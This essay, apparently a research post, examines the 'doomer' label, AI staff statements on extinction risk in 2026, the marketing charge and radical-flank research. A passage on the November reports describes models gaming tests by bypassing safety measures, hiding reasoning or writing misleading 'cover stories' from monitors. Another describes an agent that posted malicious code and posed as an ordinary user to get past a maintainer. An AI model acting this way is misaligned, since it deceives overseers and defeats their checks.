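Many critics use the word and then engage with the arguments. Dietterich complained of an "AI-doomer" perspective in ESPAI, then explained which assumption he rejected. Hanania, in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, calls Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive", but he published the exchange because it had helped him think about whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, uses a real incident, an OpenAI agent's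 breach of a Medicare portal, to argue that the serious danger is mundane and that AI companies' fixation on a "machine god" is making it worse.

An essay with a hostile title can still lead to useful discussion. One commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* objected that the essay misunderstood why people want to slow AI down. The commenter said it seemed to assume that they wanted time to build better institutions, but most of those the commenter had heard from wanted time for technical alignment work.

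Safety advocates have dismissive labels of their own, such as "denier" and "industry shill". They also explain their opponents' views by temperament. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, attributed the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's ideas to wishful thinking. Like the label "doomer", that explanation is not an argument against the ideas themselves.

### Whether the label keeps researchers quiet

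If researchers lose their colleagues' respect by sounding like doomers, some will keep their worries to themselves, and the field will look less concerned than it is. A few examples fit this idea, but all have other possible explanations. Almost a quarter of the launch signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, though they may have feared their employers more than ridicule. Anthropic has distanced itself from effective altruism, and its president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", but she may simply have been sincere.

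In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wondered whether he was too much of a conformist, "afraid to endorse anything that sounds weird or far-out or culty". He doubted it, because he had publicly said things far more likely to get him into trouble. He also wrote that when he visited the San Francisco Bay Area, his rationalist friends kept asking why he wasn't more terrified. A researcher surrounded by people like them might find it harder to admit to being calm.

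The word "doomer", or ridicule more generally, could plausibly change what AI researchers are willing to say, but no published study appears to have measured this. Polls of the public are little help, because respondents don't have to defend their answers to a hiring committee. Forlini notes that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown during the attacks on effective altruism, and that 63% of Americans in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

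ESPAI publishes answers anonymously, so embarrassment probably had little effect on them. In a future survey, a random half of the respondents could be told that their names would be published beside their estimates. Lower estimates from that half would suggest that researchers play down their concern in public, while higher estimates would suggest that they feel some pressure to sound worried.

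## What AI company staff say about extinction in private and in public

AI company staff are accused both of understating their fears about extinction in public and of overstating them. Coxon wrote in his resignation thread, which Axios quoted, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Critics of the companies think staff exaggerate the danger to make the technology sound powerful.

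### Leaving in order to speak

Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. This suggests that Hinton had not been sharing all his views on those risks, though not that Google had asked him to withhold them.

In 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, six of them anonymous, published an open letter often called the "right to warn" letter. It listed human extinction among AI's possible dangers, along with entrenched inequality and misinformation. According to The Verge Today, the signers wanted companies to create an anonymous way to report problems, not retaliate against people who speak out, and stop using agreements that forbid criticism. Such agreements could have given staff who feared extinction a legal reason to keep quiet, as well as a social one.

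Later resignations were more pointed but reached far fewer people than Coxon's. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million. Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument explains the wider reach. By September, a backlash against data centres had already turned many Americans against the industry, so Coxon had a more receptive audience.

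### The posts of September 2026

A few hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted about wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Clark was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

In his thread of 8 September, Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, claimed that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He made clear that he did not mean all of them. TechSpot quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think they must win the race because nobody else will act responsibly.

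Hubinger replied within an hour and a half. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years. He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible developers. He said the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. He added that many staff desperately want to slow down.

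Others backed Coxon's account more briefly. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, called it "a common sentiment amongst my peers" in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Alex Turner, who had worked on how to prevent AI from causing human extinction at DeepMind before leaving in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet.

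Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more careful, replying to Hubinger that he didn't know what probability he would give to "literal extinction". But he thought AI could go badly in several ways, and he called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, The Next Web reports.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, had long expected that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

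### How strong the statements were

None of these people said that building superintelligence will kill everyone. The table lists their statements, ordered roughly by the strength of their claims about extinction.

| Speaker | Outcome | Hedge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Ten years |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone, as a belief he attributes to its builders | "Could" | End of the decade |
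| Turner | AI kills everyone, as a belief held by many researchers | "Could" | None |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | "Could" | Possibly the next few years |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control, after which most people might die | Only if people build superintelligence without better alignment | "Very near term" |
| Wolfe | AI goes badly for humanity | No probability given for extinction | None |
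| Clark | AI development is moving too fast | "Not sure" | None |

Only Hubinger gave a number, and his "more than 10%" is a minimum. Someone who thought extinction was 95% likely could also have written that, although most readers would reasonably assume Hubinger meant a figure not far above 10%.

The table isn't ordered by pessimism. Wolfe may be more pessimistic than Hubinger, even though he claims less about extinction. Wolfe wrote that humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and stay on a narrow path between the bad outcomes, which sounds as if he expects things to go badly. Hubinger's figure is compatible with an 85% chance that everything turns out well.

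Some headlines preserved the speakers' hedges better than others. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* included Hubinger's number. Zeteo kept "could" in its headline but presented nine experts as warning that AI could kill us all "very soon". One of the nine, Wolfe, had declined to estimate the chance of extinction. The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Hubinger's estimate accurately, but his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presented it as a threat.

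The strongest statements also got the most views. In Zeteo's copies of the posts, Hubinger's, which gave the most alarming estimate, has 40.2 million views. That is about 80 times the 506,000 views for the post by Wolfe, who works at a rival company and declined to give an estimate. Wolfe posted later and has a less prominent job, so his wording can't explain the whole difference.

### The reports of November 2026

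Two months later, the press reported employees' worries about models that already existed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Its more than two dozen unnamed sources, who were familiar with the companies' internal debates, said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

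The sources described two technical problems. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating, including by bypassing safety measures when that raises their score. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before acting, but the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story". One researcher said that if companies keep making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

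Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Staff also debated keeping the best models for internal use. One version of the Axios headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which overstates the view of those who thought the problems were fixable.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Anthropic seems right about the danger that worries Christiano most, since a system could escape or help build its successor without having any customers. Holding back a release would therefore do less to reassure frightened staff than it might appear.

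Christiano's public warnings had become stronger by then. In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risks within six to twelve months. His example was a Claude agent that had posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share software, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the person maintaining the project got in its way, the agent posed as an ordinary user to make the request look reasonable.

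Again, he was warning of a takeover rather than extinction. His warnings are also weak evidence about OpenAI's staff. According to Constantin, he thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he did not say whether anyone there supported one.

### Whether staff are more frightened than they sound

Coxon claimed that people building AI fear extinction and that they choose milder words for the press. His colleagues' replies are good evidence for the first claim, at least for part of Anthropic, and much weaker evidence for the second. Hubinger and Benton endorsed his account in general terms, but neither gave an example of someone saying one thing to colleagues and another to a journalist.

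Anthropic's leaders had publicly acknowledged that they considered extinction possible. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists company co-founders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah among the signers of the 2023 extinction statement. Coxon himself told Axios that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" about the potential for human extinction (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). If they soften this view in public, they must therefore do so by stating it less often or less plainly.

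Dario Amodei's public language is a possible example. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that Anthropic mostly worries about threats "to the lives of millions of people", whereas extinction would kill about eight billion. He may have chosen the smaller number to sound sensible, as Coxon alleges, or he might just as easily have been describing a danger he considers nearer or more likely.

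Axios wrote in September that its journalists had spoken privately over several months to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked". That supports Coxon, but someone can be spooked by cyberattacks, or by losing control of a model, without expecting everyone to die.

The anonymous sources in the November report mostly described fears about control and safe release, while Hubinger had already said something stronger about extinction under his own name. This is rough evidence that fear of public ridicule isn't the main thing keeping staff quiet about extinction, since one might then expect anonymous sources to be blunter than named ones.

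The anonymous sources were much blunter about their employers. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Private and public talk may therefore differ most about the companies' conduct rather than the probability of extinction. That would be unsurprising, because researchers risk their jobs if they accuse Anthropic's leaders of greed, but not if they give a p(doom) of 20%, which those leaders have more or less done themselves.

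These complaints also seem to conflict with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. He may have meant senior researchers rather than executives. Executives might also worry a great deal but press ahead because they think rivals would be worse, and their staff could mistake this for indifference. Even if concern does rise with seniority, the reason may not be that senior people know more. Those who joined Anthropic early chose a small company with an unusual interest in safety, and many of them are probably senior now.

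Social pressure can lead people to hide either their worry about extinction or their doubts about it. According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian members of parliament that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. By contrast, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says he and his friends elsewhere find that people at the leading AI companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. In such an office, employees who think the danger is exaggerated may keep quiet, in which case private conversations would make the staff seem more worried than they are.

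By November, company leaders were speaking more plainly in public, and any gap between private and public statements that existed in September had probably narrowed. Sam Altman, for example, said a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development was the most important thing the company had published in a while.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Axios reported that some people saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder and others as "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, explains that frightening people could help to sell AI because investors have put enormous sums into the technology and need to believe that it is extraordinarily powerful.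 He reasons that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation would also seem capable of routine work such as answering emails.

Coxon is unlikely to have been secretly promoting AI companies. Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if his warnings made investors keener on AI companies in general. But he had publicly accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, and those statements seem unlikely to raise the value of his shares.

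Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, promised a sceptic that he and his colleagues were scared and that this was not "galaxy brained marketing". He said he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving. His post is weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, because the trade was hypothetical and someone marketing AI would also deny it.

The warnings carried commercial risks. White House adviser David Sacks demanded that Anthropic's share sale be put on hold until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Anthropic went public anyway, but a company would not normally choose a marketing campaign that gave officials a reason to block its share sale. Hubinger had also said that his employer did not know how to make its future product safe. Admitting that a company may be unable to control its model is much less flattering to the company than calling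 the model immensely powerful.

Coxon planned some of the publicity. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and suspects that he also asked safety groups in advance to spread the word. Lambert considers this normal practice and thinks Coxon was sincere. Coxon never hid that he wanted people to hear his warning, and arranging coverage gives no reason to think he wanted them to buy Anthropic's products.

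The warnings could still benefit the companies commercially. Serazio argues that they are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that they can be both alarmist and advertising. A terrified researcher's post could raise the company's share price, and the company might then have little reason to discourage such posts, even if it never asked for them. The benefit therefore doesn't show that the researcher was lying, since an honest warning can also help the company.

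Although Lambert thinks Coxon is honest, he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He accepts that many insiders bet early on AI's progress and have repeatedly been right. But he argues that this record doesn't make them right about what happens when AI starts improving itself, and he expects smaller gains from self-improvement than they do. His argument is a better reason to doubt Hubinger's 10% estimate than any theory about Hubinger's motives.

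### The staff who did not post

Volunteered posts can't show how common a belief is. For example, two hypothetical companies each have 1,000 researchers. At the first, 800 think there is at least a 10% chance of extinction, and one in a hundred of them posts about it. At the second, only 80 think so, but one in ten of them posts. Each company produces eight alarming posts, so a journalist who collected them couldn't tell at which company the belief was more common.

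Replies to a viral thread are a particularly bad sample. People who agreed with Coxon had an obvious reason to join in, while those who disagreed would have had to contradict a colleague in front of millions of people. Each reply also made the next one easier. Lichtenberg compares the reaction to what economists call a cascade, in which people copy an opinion because many others seem to hold it. Cascades can spread true or false beliefs, but either way they can make agreement look wider than it is.

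The people who replied were also unusual. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety at Anthropic, so they and their closest colleagues probably focus more on catastrophe than the average employee does. The same may be true of Wang's "peers".

Some company staff disagree. Yann LeCun dismissed fears of extinction for years while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and Coxon's remark about OpenAI implies that many people there were less worried than he was. Even if no serving staff at Anthropic or OpenAI prominently rebutted the claims in September, that would not show that everyone agreed. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may see no need to say so, and may not want to seem careless about safety just before a share sale.

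Lambert writes that many employees of the leading companies share Coxon's views, but he is "not sure it's a majority". The July statement does not mention extinction, so it doesn't show whether most employees share those views.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a poll of its staff on extinction. Either company could easily ask every employee anonymously for the probability that AI causes the death of all humans by a given date, ask separately about permanent loss of control, and publish the answers by job and seniority along with the response rate. That would test Marks's claim directly. To test Coxon's, the poll would also need to ask whether employees had ever given a journalist a lower figure than the one they gave in the poll.

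## Whether stark warnings cost safety advocates allies in the field

Jacob Coxon's September 2026 warning encouraged several of his former colleagues to speak up, Axios reported. Two days later, it also led Marcus to write that "Doomers" probably have no clue how to change anything in the real world. Marcus wants governments to regulate AI, so he is the kind of critic safety advocates would like as an ally.

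Advocates disagree about which reaction is more typical. Some expect stark warnings to put researchers off. A researcher who thinks an advocate is overconfident about extinction may trust that advocate less on everything else, including easily checked claims about current models. Colleagues might also treat related research, such as work on detecting deception in language models, as part of a doomsday campaign.

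Other advocates expect the warnings to help. A scientist who asks for compulsory safety tests sounds moderate next to one who demands a worldwide halt. Researchers who worry privately may also find it easier to say so after someone else has said something more extreme.

A stark warning could win over some researchers and put off others. If it persuades 80 out of 1,000 researchers to support safety work and leads 80 others to stop supporting it, total support stays the same, and anyone who looked only at the total would think the warning had no effect.

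### Evidence from other movements

Sociologists call the effect of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals increase support for the moderates and negative if they reduce it. Haines writes in *Radical Flank Effects* that how radical a group is depends on how legitimate outsiders consider its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. MIRI could count as radical because of its language and its demand for a halt, but its tactics (books, reports and testimony to parliaments) are conventional.

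That distinction mattered in two online experiments, with 2,772 people in total, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). Participants read about two groups in the same movement, and the researchers randomly varied the first group's demands and tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals for food. Its members either marched peacefully or did things like blocking traffic and throwing blood and entrails over meat trucks. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels over 15 years or to end their use within one. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

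Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The table shows average support for that group, with higher numbers meaning more support. The two experiments used different scales.

| What participants had read about the first group | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demands, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
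| Moderate demands, extreme tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, extreme tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Extreme tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, a small effect. Radical demands did not significantly change support for the moderates, but they lowered support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group was 4.46 when its demands were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical.

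MIRI best fits the second row, since its demands are radical and its tactics are peaceful. If ML researchers reacted as these participants did, MIRI would lose a lot of support because of its demands, but support for moderate safety researchers would change little.

There are good reasons to doubt that ML researchers would react in the same way. Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics mattered more than demands because members of the public judge a group by what it does. Researchers assess claims for a living, so they may care more about what a group says. An extinction claim is also a prediction, and neither experiment included a group that exaggerated its evidence. Scientists can respect people whose demands they disagree with, but they are less likely to forgive a claim that looks careless.

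Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may have made the moderates look better by contrast. They add that the effect could weaken or reverse if opponents convinced people that the two groups were really one. David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" could lead people to see the safety movement as a single group.

Other experiments also suggest that much of the damage falls on the radicals. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed 485 people fake newspaper articles about a dispute over sustainable catering at a British university, and 455 people fake articles about an American campaign against fracking. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the second.

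Stark warnings may also reduce support for the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports that extreme tactics made people less supportive of the cause in three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Its definition of extreme tactics includes "inflammatory rhetoric", which is closer to extinction messaging than stone-throwing is. But Simpson and colleagues looked for a loss of support for the wider cause and found none. Scientists also may not find a calm prediction of human extinction inflammatory.

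### MIRI's reasons for speaking bluntly

Some people advise safety advocates to talk about job losses or terrorism and leave extinction out. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against this, which he and Yudkowsky share:

- **Honesty.** People notice when an advocate argues from a danger that the advocate considers secondary, and conclude that the advocate is confused or hiding something.
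- **Reception.** In his experience, frank conversations about superintelligence go much better than attempts to steer people towards issues such as deepfakes.
- **Policy.** Measures against deepfakes, or even against terrorists who use AI, would not stop companies from building superintelligence.
- **Time.** There may not be enough of it to introduce people to the subject gradually over many years.

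The argument from honesty is persuasive for someone who believes, as MIRI's leaders do, that extinction is very likely, but it doesn't support unhedged claims in general. A researcher who puts the chance at 15% and tells people that everyone will die is exaggerating. Soares's advice to say what you believe would therefore lead most worried researchers to say something milder than the title of his book.

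His evidence about reception comes mostly from outside the field. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he writes that he and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment on the book before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. Most of the people they asked who work in AI declined. They may have disagreed with the book, been busy or worried about their employers, but their silence is not evidence that bluntness works on researchers.

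Some safety advocates think Soares has identified the wrong cause. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of their views, but thought this was mostly a matter of personal confidence and preferred statements that leave listeners free to disagree. Another doubted that many advocates hold back for the reasons Soares gives. A third regretted having been too cautious and partly blamed the prevailing advice, which is weak evidence that blunt colleagues make it easier for others to speak.

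People who favor milder language often argue that it helps build coalitions. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post about the one-sentence 2023 statement, liked the statement partly because a simple sentence makes it easier to bring a broad group together. With a similar aim, Vael Gates advises offering researchers concrete problems close to their own work, so that they can contribute before they have made up their minds about extinction.

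Soares concedes that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash, but he treats this as a problem of tone, separate from the content he wants people to be brave about. Critics such as Christiano think the content itself is overconfident, and that stating it more politely would not fix that.

### The pause letter and AI ethics researchers

The 2023 pause letter failed to bring safety advocates together with researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, but all four rejected the letter within days.

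*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, supports some proposals in the letter calling for an AI pause, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but calls them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The statement attributes AI's harms to the people and companies that deploy it, and asks for regulation of transparency and labour practices.

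The pause letter was fairly mild and never mentioned extinction, so the charge of "fearmongering" was probably not mainly about its wording. Its policy proposal mattered somewhat more. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. But she also thought FLI took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that suited its supporters. The four researchers evidently distrusted FLI before they read the letter, since they wrote that it was no surprise from a "longtermist" organisation, meaning one that gives great weight to the far future.

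This older disagreement about where the danger comes from was probably the main reason the four researchers didn't sign FLI's letter. If companies are the problem, even a politely worded warning about powerful machines distracts attention from them. The researchers might have signed a letter about watermarks and working conditions, but a change of tone alone would not have persuaded them.

AI safety and AI ethics research were already fairly separate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the fields, so a few people leaving could separate them further.

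The 83.1% figure may exaggerate the division. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. They also treated the six years as a single period, so their results can't show whether the pause letter widened the gap.

### The academic split over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 shows more clearly how researchers divide over a specific policy. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. According to TIME, it would have required companies that train large AI models to test them rigorously for dangerous capabilities.

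The bill's best-known academic supporters used hedged language. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They warned of attacks on infrastructure, dangerous weapons and "other forms of catastrophic harm", but did not mention extinction. They stressed that the bill would let companies assess their own risks, require no licence, and apply only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

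Many of their colleagues opposed the bill anyway. The critics listed by Fortune (2024) include Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce's news service, reported that faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at several University of California campuses had signed a statement against it. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reports that the bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers as supporters. The academics who took a public position are not a representative sample, so these lists can't show which side most academics took.

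The opponents' reasons were mostly about policy. By mid-September, 228 people had signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, though only nine gave their occupation as professor. Three opponents gave their reasons without complaining about extinction talk. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley wrote that the bill would kill open-source models, which researchers need even for work on AI safety. Surya Ganguli of Stanford also defended open source and wanted California to regulate uses of AI instead. William Wang of Santa Barbara feared that the bill would divert resources from university teaching and research.

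Some other opponents objected to the bill's association with warnings of existential risk. CalChamber reported that Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, told the bill's backers it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". One signer of the veto letter dismissed "doomsayers who have no evidence". Fortune noted that one supporter, Dan Hendrycks, ran the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement a year earlier. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, mocked the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruists.

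Critics still associated the carefully worded bill with fears of extinction because they also looked at who supported it. This resembles a negative radical flank effect, in which a moderate proposal suffers from the reputation of its more extreme supporters. However, the clearest examples come from a politician and an investor, and the professors' objections would have applied to the bill no matter who sponsored it.

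In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) replied to Li that he had "enormous respect" for her work and called the bill a "light touch". The two researchers disagreed politely even about such a modest bill, so stark warnings probably don't explain the whole split.

Newsom vetoed the bill, and its supporters drew opposite lessons. A friend of Soares who had helped write it thought it was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had been a bit weaker. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thought requiring annual reports made no sense as a response to a danger that would kill everyone, and that people could tell something was "fishy". He accepts in MIRI's essay that the veto fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for either.

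Some evidence for the friend's view came the following year. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reports that AI academics signed a letter supporting a voluntary testing bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, and that milder proposals were winning over people who had opposed the wider one. Apparently, a less demanding policy can win critics' support even if their views about extinction don't change. Soares could fairly reply that a voluntary scheme would do little to stop superintelligence, so advocates had gained allies by asking for something else.

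### Critics who want regulation without the extinction claim

Marcus has repeatedly supported safety advocates' policies while rejecting their prediction of extinction. He signed the 2023 pause letter, but not the extinction statement that followed two months later. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he wondered why developers who really believed in the danger kept working on AI. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, he told Li that he favoured SB 1047 because nobody had offered another serious proposal. Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was warning that AI would lead to deaths and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks were enough.

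The extinction claim is probably why advocates did not get his signature in May 2023, but they still have his support for regulation. He also does not reject everyone who makes the claim. In his September 2026 essay, he defended Coxon against false attacks and welcomed what the resignation thread revealed about the thinking inside AI companies.

Marcus's main complaint is that a decade of extinction talk has enriched AI companies, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone warns that AI will kill us all. The warnings may have caused the investment, but he gives no evidence that they did. AI models improved rapidly over the same decade, which would have given investors good reason to put money in even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Even if he is wrong, advocates can still lose him as an ally because he believes this.

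Gebru makes a related accusation in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She says company leaders present their products as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, and she calls the result "regulatory capture". This is a serious charge against the companies, but it fits MIRI poorly because the worldwide halt it advocates would be nearly the opposite of self-regulation.

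People who disagree about extinction can still agree about slowing down AI companies. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the predictions of extinction but considers the likely harms worrying and avoidable. He points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with large language models, so slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI in general. An advocate of a halt could work with him on slowing those companies, though probably not in a campaign that claims everyone will die.

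### Support for safety research since 2016

ML researchers' support for safety research has grown since 2016, which suggests that stark warnings may not have seriously damaged the cause among them. In the ESPAI surveys, about half of respondents in 2016 said society should give AI safety research more priority than it currently gets, and about 70% said so in both 2022 and 2023.

Most of the increase in support came before the pause letter and the extinction statement, which both appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Support then hardly changed in the year when extinction became a mainstream subject. The 2023 warnings don't seem to have caused either a collapse or a surge in support, which fits neither prediction well.

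The trend doesn't show what effect those warnings had, because ChatGPT became popular in the same year. Impressive products might have increased support for safety research while alarming rhetoric reduced it, or the reverse. Advocates can't simply take credit for the earlier increase either. Warnings about superintelligence were circulating between 2016 and 2022, but AI was also becoming much more capable, and researchers were learning more about its ordinary failures. Someone can want more safety research for reasons other than extinction, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice.

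AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions in each survey, which makes the results easier to compare, but the respondents changed. The field grew enormously after 2016, so the increase may partly reflect new researchers arriving rather than existing ones changing their minds. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two.

Even a constant 70% is hard to interpret, because respondents were asked about the priority of safety research relative to its current level. If safety research grew between 2022 and 2023, people who still wanted more of it in 2023 were asking for a higher total than before. The question was also about research, not the people who promote it, so a researcher could want twice as much alignment work and still refuse to appear publicly with Yudkowsky.

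### An experiment that could separate wording from policy

An experiment comparing researchers' reactions to a hedged essay and an unhedged one would show how they judge the essay's writer. To show whether stark warnings make other safety researchers lose allies, it would also have to measure support for someone who had not given the warning.

An experiment could randomly assign ML researchers to read one of six versions of an essay. Each version would say that superintelligence carries serious risks, has a 10% chance of killing everyone, or will kill everyone, and would demand either a worldwide halt or compulsory testing of the largest models. All participants would then read the same description of a modest research project at a different organisation, such as one on detecting when AI systems cheat in tests. They would say whether they trusted the essay's writer, and whether they would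 collaborate on the project or recommend it to a student.

If the effect were about as big as the one Simpson and colleagues found for extreme tactics, a study would need roughly 800 researchers for each of the three wordings to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is 2,400 in total, or 400 for each version of the essay. Recruiting that many would be difficult but possible, since ESPAI got 2,778 respondents in 2023.

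Some participants should read about the project a week after the essay, because a contrast that makes moderates look reasonable might fade while a bad impression of the whole field remained. The researchers could also measure behaviour by letting participants donate part of their payment to a real project of the same kind, or sign a public call for compulsory testing under their own names.

If support for the project fell after the essay claiming that everyone will die, whichever demand came with it, stark wording would be driving away moderates' allies. If trust in the writer fell but support for the project did not, the bluntness would be hurting only the writer. If support fell after every essay that demanded a halt, however mild its warning, advocates would gain very little by softening their language while keeping the demand.
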